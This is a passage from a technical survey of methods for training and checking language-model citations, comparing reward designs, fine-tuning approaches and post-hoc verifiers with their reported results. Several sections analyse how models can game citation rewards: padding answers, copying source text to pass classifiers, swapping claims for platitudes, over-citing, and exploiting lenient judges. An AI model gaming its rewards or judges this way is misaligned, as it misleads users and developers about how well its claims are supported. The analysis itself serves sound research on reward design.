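| SFT, then GRPO with provenance reward only | 60.32 | 38.72 | 24.60 | 54.97 | 2.71 |
| SFT, then GRPO with content reward only | 24.67 | 36.85 | 11.94 | 25.06 | 2.20 |

Nearly all of the gain in provenance F1 came from supervised fine-tuning, which added 18 points. GRPO with both rewards added 0.73. During GRPO, precision rose by 1.7 points but recall fell by 0.4, even though the provenance reward was designed to reduce missed citations. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the average over 658 answers has a standard error of about 1.2, so a gain of 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

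This is a little surprising, because the paper's training curves show both rewards rising over roughly 450 steps of GRPO. Perhaps the model improved mostly on its training questions, which may have numbered only about 700. Or GRPO may have made the model's random samples more consistent without changing its most probable answers much. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

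GRPO raised the judge's score from 2.62 to 3.14, a larger gain than SFT's. The score is the average of five ratings, one for the text and four for provenance (one overall and one for each relation type). A relation type that the model fails to use gets a zero, so a model can raise its score considerably by using the rarer labels more often. This may explain part of the gain, because the GRPO examples contain a larger share of compression and inference than the test set. Wei and colleagues do not break down the ratings for the SFT-only model, so the gain could also have come from something else.

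The version trained with only the provenance reward reached an F1 of 60.32, the highest in the paper, but its answers got worse. BLEU, which measures how much of the generated wording occurs in the reference, fell from 41.82 to 24.60. METEOR, which gives more weight to covering the reference, fell only from 59.96 to 54.97. Answers that contain the right material along with a lot of padding would produce this pattern, and the provenance reward does little to discourage padding.

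With the content reward alone, every measure collapsed, including ROUGE-L, which the reward directly uses. The reward measures overlap sentence by sentence and does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing only the sentences most likely to score well. METEOR fell by more than half, which is consistent with very short answers. Wei and colleagues do not report answer lengths for either version, and they offer the more general explanation that neither reward is enough alone. The final mixture trades about nine points of provenance F1 for readable answers. Because the weights are not public, nobody can tell whether another mixture would have kept more of both.

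### What the comparison leaves open

The large gain from SFT shows that a small model can learn ReFInE's conventions from perhaps 1,650 examples. The comparison with the 14 other models is uneven, however, because GenProve had seen many answers annotated this way and the others had seen only one. GenProve learned, for instance, that a sentence usually gets two triples, and roughly where the annotators drew the line between quotation and compression. Before training, Qwen3-8B was 12 points behind GLM-4.5, and afterward it was 6.7 points ahead, so GLM-4.5 would very likely overtake it again after the same training. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may do better even without training.

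Wei and colleagues did not directly compare citing during writing with citing afterwards. They could have done so by training a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the same ReFInE examples to add tags to finished answers, then checking which copy matched the annotation more often. Their results show that training helps a model to cite while it writes, but not that the writer is the best one to record its sources. The annotation was itself added after the answers were written, which gives some reason to think that a trained annotator would do well too.

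### Errors and limits

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe three patterns of error that they found across models, without saying how common each one is.

- In unsynchronised provenance, the answer and its tags drift apart during writing. Their example correctly names a roller coaster, Titan, but has no tag.
- Incomplete coverage means that some of the required evidence is missing. A model names George Weah as the first non-European winner of the Ballon d'Or and cites one source, where the reference adds a second sentence about the change in eligibility rules and cites another source as well.
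- In incorrect localisation, the tag is well formed but points to the wrong place. A model writes that koalas mainly eat eucalyptus leaves and cites a sentence about koalas living in eucalyptus forests. The sentence that supports the claim is in the next document.

The main text adds a fourth, the wrong relation type. In its example, two answers say what Elon Musk paid for Twitter. The first, "The final price of the deal was $44 billion", has two source sentences labelled as inference, although it copies one of them word for word. The second, "Musk acquired Twitter for $44 billion", has the same two sentences labelled as compression. The provenance F1 between the two answers is zero.

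These errors differ a lot in how much harm they do. A reader who follows the link in the Twitter answer finds the price at once and can ignore the label. A reader who follows the koala link finds nothing about food, and may conclude that the claim is unsupported, or glance at the word "eucalyptus" and assume it is supported. Yet the provenance reward is zero in both cases. An entailment model would probably catch the koala error and accept the Twitter citation, but GenProve's training doesn't include one.

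The method also has practical limits. ReFInE is mainly in English. GenProve has no valid source to cite if the search that precedes it retrieves nothing relevant. The tags also make answers longer, which Wei and colleagues say slows generation slightly. The slowdown may be larger than that, because if a triple takes about ten tokens, the average answer carries 75 tokens of provenance on top of perhaps 125 tokens of text.

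Wei and colleagues are more worried about how people will read the tags. They recommend using GenProve only where people also check the output, because precise, typed links may lead readers to trust an answer more than they should. The labels may also retain biases from GPT-4o or from the experts who corrected them, especially for inference, where judgement plays the largest part.

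## Other ways of training models to cite evidence

GenProve's reward measures agreement with an annotation, so someone has to annotate every training answer first. Most other methods avoid this step by scoring the evidence directly. Some use human raters, some use a classifier or a language model, and some check whether the citations lead to a known answer. A model can score well on each of these signals while citing badly.

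### Human preferences and exact quotes

Menick and colleagues had their model, GopherCite, write its evidence in a special syntax so that a program could check that each quote was verbatim. People then judged whether the quote supported the answer. Menick and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers raters will prefer. They used its scores to pick the best of several candidate answers and as the reward for reinforcement learning, and they report large improvements from both.

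The scores also let GopherCite decline to answer when even the best candidate gets a low score. This is useful for citation, because a model that must always answer will sometimes have nothing suitable to cite.

Exact matching rules out invented quotes, but a verbatim quote can still mislead. From the notice about the Eiffel Tower's stairs, a model could quote "The east staircase closes for painting" to support the claim that the stairs are shut in June. The quote leaves out the dates, which come later in the sentence, so anyone who reads only the quote has no reason to object. The reward model is another weak point because it only predicts what raters would prefer, and reinforcement learning favours any answers that it overrates.

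### Entailment scores as rewards

By 2024 the ALCE benchmark offered an automatic substitute for human ratings. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues turned ALCE's metrics into three rewards:

- For correctness, the model gains 0.2 for each key fact that its answer contains and loses 0.2 for each one it misses. The facts come from lists supplied with the datasets.
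- For citation recall, it gains 0.2 for each sentence that the cited passages entail and loses 0.2 for each of the others.
- For citation precision, it gains 0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence and loses 0.2 for each one that does not.

The training applies the recall reward at the last token of each sentence and the precision reward at the bracket that closes each citation. A bad citation therefore gets its own penalty, unlike in GRPO.

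The researchers started from LLaMA-2-7B, which hardly cited anything when they prompted it, so they first fine-tuned it on cited answers from ChatGPT. They then used the rewards in two steps. In rejection sampling, the model writes several continuations for each sentence, a search keeps the ones with the highest rewards, and the model trains on the best complete answer. Reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization followed. The table gives citation scores on two of ALCE's datasets, ASQA (ambiguous questions) and ELI5 (how and why questions from an online forum):

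| Version | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 14.1 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| After imitating ChatGPT | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Then both steps, one overall reward per answer | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Then both steps, fine-grained rewards | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 74.7 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 47.6 |

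As with GenProve, most of the gain came from imitation. But the rewards added much more here than GRPO added to GenProve's provenance F1, and they made a small model outperform the one it had imitated. Assigning each reward to the part of the answer it applied to also worked better than giving the whole answer a single combined reward. On QAMPARI, ALCE's third dataset, where the answers are lists, the rewards added only about one point.

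These gains are hard to interpret because the same classifier gave the training rewards and graded the test. It disagrees with human judges fairly often, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the classifier. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of claims that were factual hardly changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. Answers also got shorter, from about 3.4 sentences to 2.9.

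Huang and colleagues also tried removing some of the rewards, using rejection sampling on one dataset at a time. Without the two citation rewards, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 49.5, while answers got longer and included slightly more of the key facts. Without the correctness reward, the share of right answers the model found on QAMPARI fell from 17.5% to 12.6%, and its citations there didn't improve.

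A correctness reward can even make citations worse. On ELI5, the retrieved passages contained only 9.1% of the reference claims, yet ChatGPT's answers contained 13.5%, so some of those claims must have come from its weights. A model rewarded for such facts has no passage that supports them, and its best option for the citation score is to cite a passage anyway, in case the classifier accepts it.

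Some of the errors that remained after training fit this description. The researchers read 30 answers and reported percentages that correspond to 19 errors. In 12, the model misread its passages, usually by distorting a single one. In another, it attached the wrong passage number to a correct paraphrase. The other six were redundant citations, which can occur when no passage is relevant and the model answers from memory but cites passages despite the penalty.

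The answers also stayed closer to the wording of their sources after training. Copied sentences are among the most likely to pass an entailment classifier, so a reward based on one encourages copying. Copying makes citations easier to check, but it also raises the score without improving the model's ability to combine or explain its evidence. The paper does not report how much copying increased.

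### Imitating cited answers

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward for the model to exploit, but its standard loss gives citation markers little weight. Yu and colleagues tried to fix this in C2-Cite by changing how the model represents a citation.

C2-Cite marks each document with its own token instead of a bracketed number. A model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and C2-Cite sets the marker's embedding to the average over all the tokens in the document. When the model later processes the marker in its own answer, the embedding gives it a rough summary of the source.

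Writing a marker takes two steps. A small classifier, which Yu and colleagues call a router, decides whether the next token should be an ordinary word or a citation. If it should be a citation, the model compares its current internal state with the average for each document and picks the closest match. Training minimises four losses together:

L = L_text + 0.2 × L_citation + 0.1 × L_router + 0.1 × L_attention

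L_text is the usual loss on ordinary words. L_citation separately penalises citing the wrong document, and L_router penalises putting a citation in the wrong place. L_attention trains the model to draw on earlier citation markers when it generates later words.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SynSciQA, a collection of synthetic cited answers that comes in three versions of increasing quality. These are average citation F1 scores over ALCE's three datasets:

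| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | C2-Cite |
|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA | 19.7 | 44.8 |
| SynSciQA+ | 25.6 | 46.6 |
| SynSciQA++ | 32.8 | 53.2 |

The same model scored 35.3 with a simple prompt and no training, so ordinary fine-tuning made its citations worse, even with the best version of the data. The new markers helped more than the better data did. When Yu and colleagues went back to ordinary marker embeddings, F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8.

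The strongest competing system was Front, from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. Front also learns from pairs of answers, with a strong model's cited answer as the good example and a weaker model's as the bad one. It scored 50.3, about three points below C2-Cite.

Learning to cite can make a model's answers worse. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA++ produced less accurate answers than fine-tuning on the same data without citations. They suggest that the citation markers disrupt patterns the model learned in pre-training. C2-Cite did better on average, but on QAMPARI it found 13.8% of the correct answers, compared with 18.6% for the prompted model.

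An average over a whole document is also imprecise. It should be good at telling a guidebook from a notice about staircases, but it is probably much worse at telling apart two guidebooks that give different opening dates, where a wrong citation would do the most harm.

### Citations scored by a language model

Entailment classifiers and lists of key facts suit short answers. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for "deep research", which means searching the web and the scientific literature several times and then writing a long report. Like GenProve, DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B. It first imitated about 16,000 example runs, most of them from GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each report against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question. DR Tulu also received smaller rewards for format, searching and citations.

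The citation reward works as follows:

1. The scoring program splits the report into claims and notes which search snippets each claim cites.
2. For a claim with citations, the judge reads all the cited snippets together and gives a support score r of 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it does, r is 0, and otherwise r is 1.
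3. The judge gives a relevance score p of 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without citations gets 1.
4. Each claim's score is f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0.

The reward combines the average of these scores with v, the share of cited snippet numbers that really occur in the search results (v is 0 if the report cites nothing):

citation reward = 0.6 × average f + 0.4 × v

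Suppose a report on the Eiffel Tower makes three claims:

| Claim | Citation | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | Guidebook | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The east staircase stays shut all May | Notice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The lifts run as usual | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average f is 0.56. Both cited snippets exist, so v is 1, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73.

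The model can raise this to 0.93 by citing the notice for the third claim, as it should. It can get the same score by replacing that useful claim with a platitude, "Paris attracts many tourists", if the judge decides that the platitude needs no source. Deleting the claim about the lifts gives 0.90.

Over-citation can also go unpenalized, because the judge reads a claim's snippets together. ALCE's precision metric would penalize a useless snippet added to a good one, since it tests each citation separately. Because v depends only on whether the snippets exist, a report whose citations support none of its claims still earns 0.4 if every snippet number is real.

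The rubric should limit some of this, since a report full of platitudes will miss most of the criteria. The criteria also change during training. GPT-4.1 compares the eight reports that the model writes for each question and adds new criteria, including negative ones that penalise bad habits. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision, but they do not say how often this happened. They plot the decline of a different habit, in which a model trained on a single question kept inserting Python code into a survey article.

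After reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. A Gemini model graded this test, while GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training, so the gain is unlikely to come only from the quirks of one judge.

The citation reward's contribution is less clear. At step 650, Shao and colleagues split the training into two runs, one with the citation reward and one without. By step 1,300 they averaged 60.6 and 61.2 respectively over four benchmarks. But both runs had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that the model could do without it for a while. In the main run, the researchers switched the citation reward off at step 650 because the judging was slow and the gains had levelled off. Citation performance later dropped, and they switched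 the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. Apparently the other rewards were not enough to keep the citations good indefinitely. Nobody ran the full training without the citation reward from the start, which would settle the matter.

The judge need not be stronger than the model it trains. When the original Qwen3-8B both wrote the criteria and served as judge, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT judges and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. A version that skipped supervised fine-tuning earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues list exploitation of the judge as one possible reason.

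A judge's instructions can make it lenient. In a separate test on genetic diseases, the researchers instructed the judge to accept a source as support if only its title was available and the title looked relevant. One of DR Tulu's published answers from that test includes the claim that variant catalogues "emphasize the need for functional characterization" of certain mutations, and cites a page listed as "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". The judge might well accept that title as relevant, but it doesn't support the claim.

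Others have since adopted this kind of reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives citation quality a weight of 0.2 in the total reward, against 0.5 for the rubric. At that weight, the platitude about Paris would add only 0.04, but this can still determine which answer GRPO favours when the other scores in a group are close.

### Evidence that leads to a right answer

An agent that searches for a short, checkable answer can learn from a simpler reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. But a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a careful search. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, propose a reward called CaRR that adds a bonus for cited evidence.

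Their training questions are puzzles with several hidden links. Take this one: an engineer's company built the tower at the entrance to the world's fair that marked the centenary of the French Revolution, so in which city was the engineer born? A language model first breaks the question into single statements with blanks for the hidden names:

- The engineer's company built the tower.
- The tower stood at the entrance to the fair.
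- The fair marked the centenary of the French Revolution.
- The engineer was born in the city.

A judge model then checks the agent's final response in three ways. The response has to name everything that a statement leaves blank. The web pages the response cites have to support the completed statement. The statement also has to connect to the answer through other supported statements.

Suppose the agent answers "Dijon" and correctly names Gustave Eiffel, the Eiffel Tower and the 1889 fair. The second statement fails because none of the cited pages mentions where the tower stood. The third fails too, although a cited page supports it, because only the second connects the fair to the tower. Two of the four statements remain, so the evidence score E is 0.5.

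The total reward is

R = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × E / E_max

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E_max is the best evidence score in the group. If another response in the group had all four statements, the agent gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. "Dijon" without any evidence earns 0.7, and a wrong city earns nothing however good the citations are.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 2,234 such puzzles. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over four search benchmarks. They gave the agents room for 64,000 tokens, as in training, or for 128,000:

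| Training | 4B model, 64k | 4B model, 128k | 30B model, 64k | 30B model, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Then GRPO, answer reward only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Then GRPO, answer and evidence | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Adding the evidence bonus raised scores by 2.6 to 8 points over the answer-only reward. With the longer limit, training on answers alone made both models slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned to settle on an answer that fitted the last few clues, a shortcut that saves tokens when space is tight but wastes the extra room.

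These figures measure right answers, and there is less evidence that citation improved. On some of the test questions, which averaged 10.1 statements each, the 30B model satisfied all three checks for 4.5 statements after supervised training. This fell to 4.0 with the answer-only reward and rose to 5.2 with the bonus. Even the best version left about half of the statements without connected support, and the bonus directly rewards the quantity that improved.

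Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against gaming by removing them from the 4B model's training. Without the check on connections, average accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 36.6 to 31.9, because agents learned to find people and places that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. When wrong answers also received the bonus, accuracy dropped to 27.1, below the model's score before reinforcement learning. If few responses in a group are right, a wrong one with decent evidence can score above the group's average, and training then makes such responses more likely. To discourage over-citation, the program reads at most 20 cited addresses per response, though the paper reports no test of that limit.

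Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge with human assessments. It was correct on 97.7% of 128 hidden names and 95.1% of 164 statements. That is reassuring, but the responses came from the model before reinforcement learning, which could train it to exploit the judge's errors. Responses from the end of training would be a harder test.

The reward does little to teach a model where to put its citations. The judge pools all the cited pages and checks whether they support each statement, so a page counts wherever in the response the agent cites it. The method also needs questions that have known answers and break down neatly into parts. Its models wrote better reports on an open-ended benchmark (41.99 against 39.30 for the answer-only reward at 30B), but that benchmark rated qualities such as insight and readability.

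### Matching a recorded citation

The simplest training signal is whether the model picks the same source a person picked. GenProve's provenance reward works this way, and the scientific literature contains a huge number of such choices. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a citation in a passage from a published paper and gives the model five actions to search a scholarly index and select the missing source. The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise.

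Training with GRPO on 350 passages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from the following year. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few test passages (95% interval 6.4 to 14.5 points). Taking the first search result for the passage's first eight content words gets 35.5%, and Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, gets 72.0%. The task is somewhat easier than finding citations in practice, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages for which at least one simple search had found the right paper.

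The model can't earn this reward by fooling a judge, because no judge is involved. It also can't invent a reference, since it has to select a paper that its search returned. But the reward doesn't test whether the paper supports the passage. Researchers cite papers to give credit as well as to supply evidence, and they sometimes cite the wrong one. A model could do well by learning which famous papers people in a field usually cite, and it gets no reward for finding a better source than the author did. Choi and colleagues accept this limitation, treat a match as a proxy, and leave support to a separate check.

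Rewarding citations does not always add much. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six models to answer in English and Hindi from numbered passages. The GRPO reward included 5 points for a correct citation, with penalties of 5 for a wrong one and 10 for citing a nonexistent passage number. After 500 steps of GRPO, the models were only marginally better than after supervised training. Pandya also warns that a correct citation may not be faithful, and none of these rewards would detect the difference.

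The quality of the examples may explain part of the difference between these results. A model trained only by imitation is unlikely to become much better than the answers it copies. The ChatGPT answers that Huang and colleagues started from had poor citations on ELI5, which left a lot for the rewards to improve, while experts had already checked GenProve's examples. DR Tulu also had the advantage of choosing its own searches, so reinforcement learning could improve both the evidence it found and how it cited that evidence.

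## The case for answering first and checking afterwards

All of these methods train the model that writes the answer. The alternative is to leave that model unchanged and have a separate process check the finished draft.

A model that misreads the notice about the east staircase will probably cite the notice for its mistake, because the same misreading affects both the sentence and the citation. A separate checker reads the notice afresh. It also has the complete draft, so it can catch contradictions, such as an answer that lists the stairs as closed until 14 May in one paragraph and directs the visitor to use them on 10 May in another. It can run new searches based on the draft's claims, including searches for evidence against them, which a GenProve triple cannot record. It needs only text, so it works with any model, including commercial models whose weights are secret. Its developers can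 switch to a better search engine or classifier without retraining the model that writes the answer.

Those are the advantages a checker could have. Existing systems achieve some of them much better than others.

### Question, search, revise

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system of this kind. It takes a finished passage from any model and works through it with PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model of the time:

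1. PaLM writes questions about everything in the passage that needs checking. It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
2. For each question, Google Search returns five web pages. RARR cuts them into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant one.
3. PaLM works out which answer the passage implies and which answer the snippet implies, and compares the two.
4. If they differ, PaLM edits the passage to agree with the snippet, changing as little as possible. RARR rejects very large edits.
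5. RARR picks up to five snippets that together best cover the questions, and attaches them as a report.

The researchers measured attribution as the share of sentences that human raters could fully attribute to the report. A system could score perfectly on this by replacing the passage with a copy of any web page, so they also measured preservation:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edits / length, 0)

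Intent is 1 if raters agree that the revision fully keeps the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Edits is the number of characters changed. Correcting 1899 to 1889 in "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." changes one of 32 characters, for a score of 0.97.

The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia:

| Passages | Attribution before editing | After RARR | After EFEC | Intent kept, RARR | Intent kept, EFEC |
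|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 | 43.4 | 48.3 | 90.0 | 16.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 | 31.5 | 51.7 | 92.6 | 6.0 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 13.2 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 95.6 | 39.7 |

EFEC often got its higher attribution by shrinking a passage to one sentence. RARR kept the passages intact, but more than half of their sentences still lacked full support, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no source. But when the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until every sentence had support, they preserved 88% of the text.

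Newer models would no doubt do better at every step, but some of RARR's errors also depend on how it searches for evidence. One draft included the claim that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article repeating it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. A checker therefore finds contrary evidence only if its queries allow for a different answer. On factual answers, the automatic scores barely differed between the two kinds of query, because an outdated article still supports an outdated claim.

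RARR also made little use of having the whole draft. In a passage on whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, it corrected the number of fingers on each hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough.

### Three jobs

RARR finds a source, checks whether it supports the claim, and corrects the text. People often call all three steps "adding citations", but a system can be good at one and bad at another. A search for "the east stairs are open on 10 May" will easily find the management's notice because the words match. Recognising that the notice contradicts the claim and rewriting the sentence without spoiling the rest of the text are separate abilities.

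In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured finding the relevant passage separately from judging whether it supports a claim. For 69% of 1,375 questions about research papers, BM25, a standard word-matching formula, gave the top rank to the passage that human annotators had chosen. Random choice would do so for 3%. But word matching is no use for judging support, because claims shared about as many words with passages that refuted them as with passages that supported them.

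Later systems divide the work differently:

| System | Finding a source | Judging support | Correcting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | Web search, one query per question | PaLM compares implied answers | Small edits |
| Citation-Enhanced Generation | Wikipedia search, one query per sentence | A language model labels each sentence | The writer tries again |
| VeriCite | Uses only passages already retrieved | Entailment classifier | Drops unsupported statements and merges the rest |
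| CiteGuard | Repeated searches of a scholarly index | Left to the searching model | None |

In *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a search retrieves Wikipedia passages for each sentence of a draft answer, and a language model uses them to label the sentence "factual" or "nonfactual". Sentences labeled factual get citations. If any sentence is labeled nonfactual, the model that wrote the draft receives the suspect claims and the passages and writes a new answer, which goes through the same check, up to a set number of rounds.

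With GPT-4 as the judge, the system flagged 54.4% of the false statements in a test set called FELM and passed 85.5% of the true ones. The average of the two is 69.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without retrieval the average fell to 61.9%, but GPT-4 reached 68.4% with no documents when prompted to reason step by step. The evidence for the rewriting stage is weak. It comes from a task where the model picks the better of two answers it is given, and the full system was right 69.5% of the time, against 68.6% for step-by-step reasoning.

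In both tests, the judge's instructions also confused whether a sentence is true with whether the passages support it. The judge had to decide whether the sentence contained factual errors, with the passages as help. It can use its own knowledge to pass "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", and the system will then cite a passage that never mentions the date. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge relies on its own knowledge of the world.

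*VeriCite* is a hybrid in which the model first drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment classifier deletes every statement that the cited passages don't support. The model then answers the question again from each useful passage on its own, and the classifier filters those statements too. Finally, the model merges the remaining statements. Compared with prompting Llama-3-8B to cite, this raised citation F1 from 69.5 to 77.7 on ASQA and from 38.3 to 59.1 on ELI5.

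On ELI5, however, all five models in the study gave less complete answers with VeriCite than with a plain prompt. ELI5's passages contain few of the facts in the reference answers, so a strict filter probably deletes many true statements that have no source. In a test on ASQA, when the researchers removed the classifier that does the checking, citation F1 fell by almost nine points but answer correctness hardly changed.

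*VeriCite* also provides some evidence for using an independent checker. On 200 ASQA questions, citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama-3-8B checked its own statements, 80.1 when the separate classifier checked them, and 79.2 when DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model, did. The comparison favors the classifier because the ALCE benchmark uses the same one for scoring, but DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as well without that advantage. However, Llama may be bad at checking any model's statements, not just its own. A fairer test would have it check another model's answers as well.

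*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) only finds sources. It gives a language model a sentence from a scientific paper with the citation removed, the task that ATTRICITE later used for training. The model can search titles and abstracts, search the text of papers, or retrieve the sentences around the missing citation. On 130 excerpts from computer science, DeepSeek-R1 found the paper that the original author had cited 68.1% of the time, and people did so 69.2% of the time. Kimi-K2, another large model, scored 59.7% on the same excerpts but only 28.3% on 20 from biomedicine. Every excerpt had a source to find, which is not true of everything a language model writes.

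The same study shows why a judge needs enough text. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong citation, but when it had only the abstract of the cited paper, it rejected more than 80% of the correct ones. With the full paper, it still rejected over 60% of them.

### When the judge is wrong

Goo and colleagues ran five automatic verifiers on the same cited answers. The most lenient found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest up to 18%. If two papers use different verifiers, a difference in their reported rates may not reflect any difference between the systems they tested.

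The verifiers also flagged different citations. For a pair of them, agreement on what to flag is

2 × (citations both flag) / (flags by the first + flags by the second)

If two verifiers each flag 20 citations and six are the same, their agreement is 12/40, or 0.30. Agreement among three of the verifiers ranged from 0.27 to 0.30, so when one flagged a citation, another usually did not.

Even a decent verifier raises many false alarms when most citations are good. On SciFact, a set of human-labelled scientific claims, the lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted 46% and caught 92%. If 50 of 1,000 citations were bad, the lenient verifier would catch 27 of them at those rates and wrongly flag 95 good ones. GPT-4o would catch 46 and wrongly flag 513. Ordinary answers seem to contain easier cases than SciFact does, since even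 the strictest verifier flagged less than a fifth of them.

Goo and colleagues propose to accept that the verifier is imperfect and choose its threshold statistically. They take n citations that people have marked as unsupported, sort them by the verifier's score, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than number k from the bottom:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the share of bad citations they are willing to miss. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If a new bad citation resembles the other 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the rule catches it at least 90% of the time.

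The guarantee depends on the calibration cases resembling the cases being checked. Goo and colleagues set a threshold using easy cases, in which the cited passage was an unrelated part of the right paper. That threshold caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Human readers are also most likely to miss these harder cases. Recalibrating on similar cases restores the guarantee, but someone has to label them first, and people then have more flags to review.

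Studies disagree about how well language-model judges match human judgments. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini showed excellent agreement with the majority of three annotators when classifying citation failures, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers policy questions, GPT-5.4 reached only 0.40 on whether answers were grounded in the retrieved text. Yet the average score it gave was almost the same as the human average (1.67 against 1.63 out of 2), so matching averages are weak evidence that a judge is right about a particular answer.

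Human judgments of support are also imperfect. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and human assessors chose the same label 56% of the time when the humans labelled from scratch, and that most disagreements involved partial support. A second person who reviewed the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor.

### What a second pass costs

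If a passage leads to six questions, RARR calls PaLM three times to write them, six times to compare answers and up to six times to edit, and runs six web searches. VeriCite needs up to 12 calls for a question with five passages, compared with one for ordinary generation. CiteGuard processes roughly 15,000 to 19,000 tokens per citation, which costs half a cent with DeepSeek-R1 and 12 cents with GPT-4o, or $1 to $24 for a survey article with 200 citations. The delay may matter more than the cost, since readers must either wait for the check or start on a draft that may change.

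The search is harder when a claim rests on several sources. Worledge and colleagues found that two commercial systems left many sentences without any citation, and suggest that the systems were looking for one source that supported the whole sentence. No single document supports the total of 13,000 visitors in the earlier example. A checker could try combinations, but 20 candidate sentences make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A model that has just added two figures could in principle cite both at once.

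A checker can also find good support for a claim that the writer got from somewhere else, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

### Claims that no supplied document covers

Suppose the visitor also asks who built the tower, and the model answers from its weights that Gustave Eiffel's company did. Neither the guidebook nor the notice mentions this, so GenProve has nothing valid to cite. RARR can search for a page that supports the claim, and in its tests PaLM wrote the factual answers without any documents. This is the best argument for checking afterwards, because better training on supplied documents would not let a model cite a source it wasn't given.

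One reply is to teach the model where its own knowledge came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) continued the pre-training of a small model, TinyLlama, on documents that each carried an identifier. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and give the identifier of the document behind each answer. They used only half of the documents in fine-tuning, to test whether the model could cite the others.

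The 100,000 documents combined facts about invented people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Each identifier consisted of the first three letters of each surname in the document, with the surnames in random order, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". Software restricted the model to identifiers that existed.

When the identifier appeared only at the end of a document, the model learned to produce it after the full text but not after a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked. The model then answered 88.8% of questions about the other documents correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. The second figure fell to 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers.

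Repetition lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Putting the identifier at the end also worked if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. This harmed prose prediction less but made answers longer. Both methods required several copies of each document with the sentences shuffled.

The experiment was also much simpler than real pre-training. The model had only 1.1 billion parameters, the sentences followed templates, and every fact belonged to exactly one document. On the web, thousands of pages give the opening date of the Eiffel Tower, and it isn't obvious which one a model should cite.

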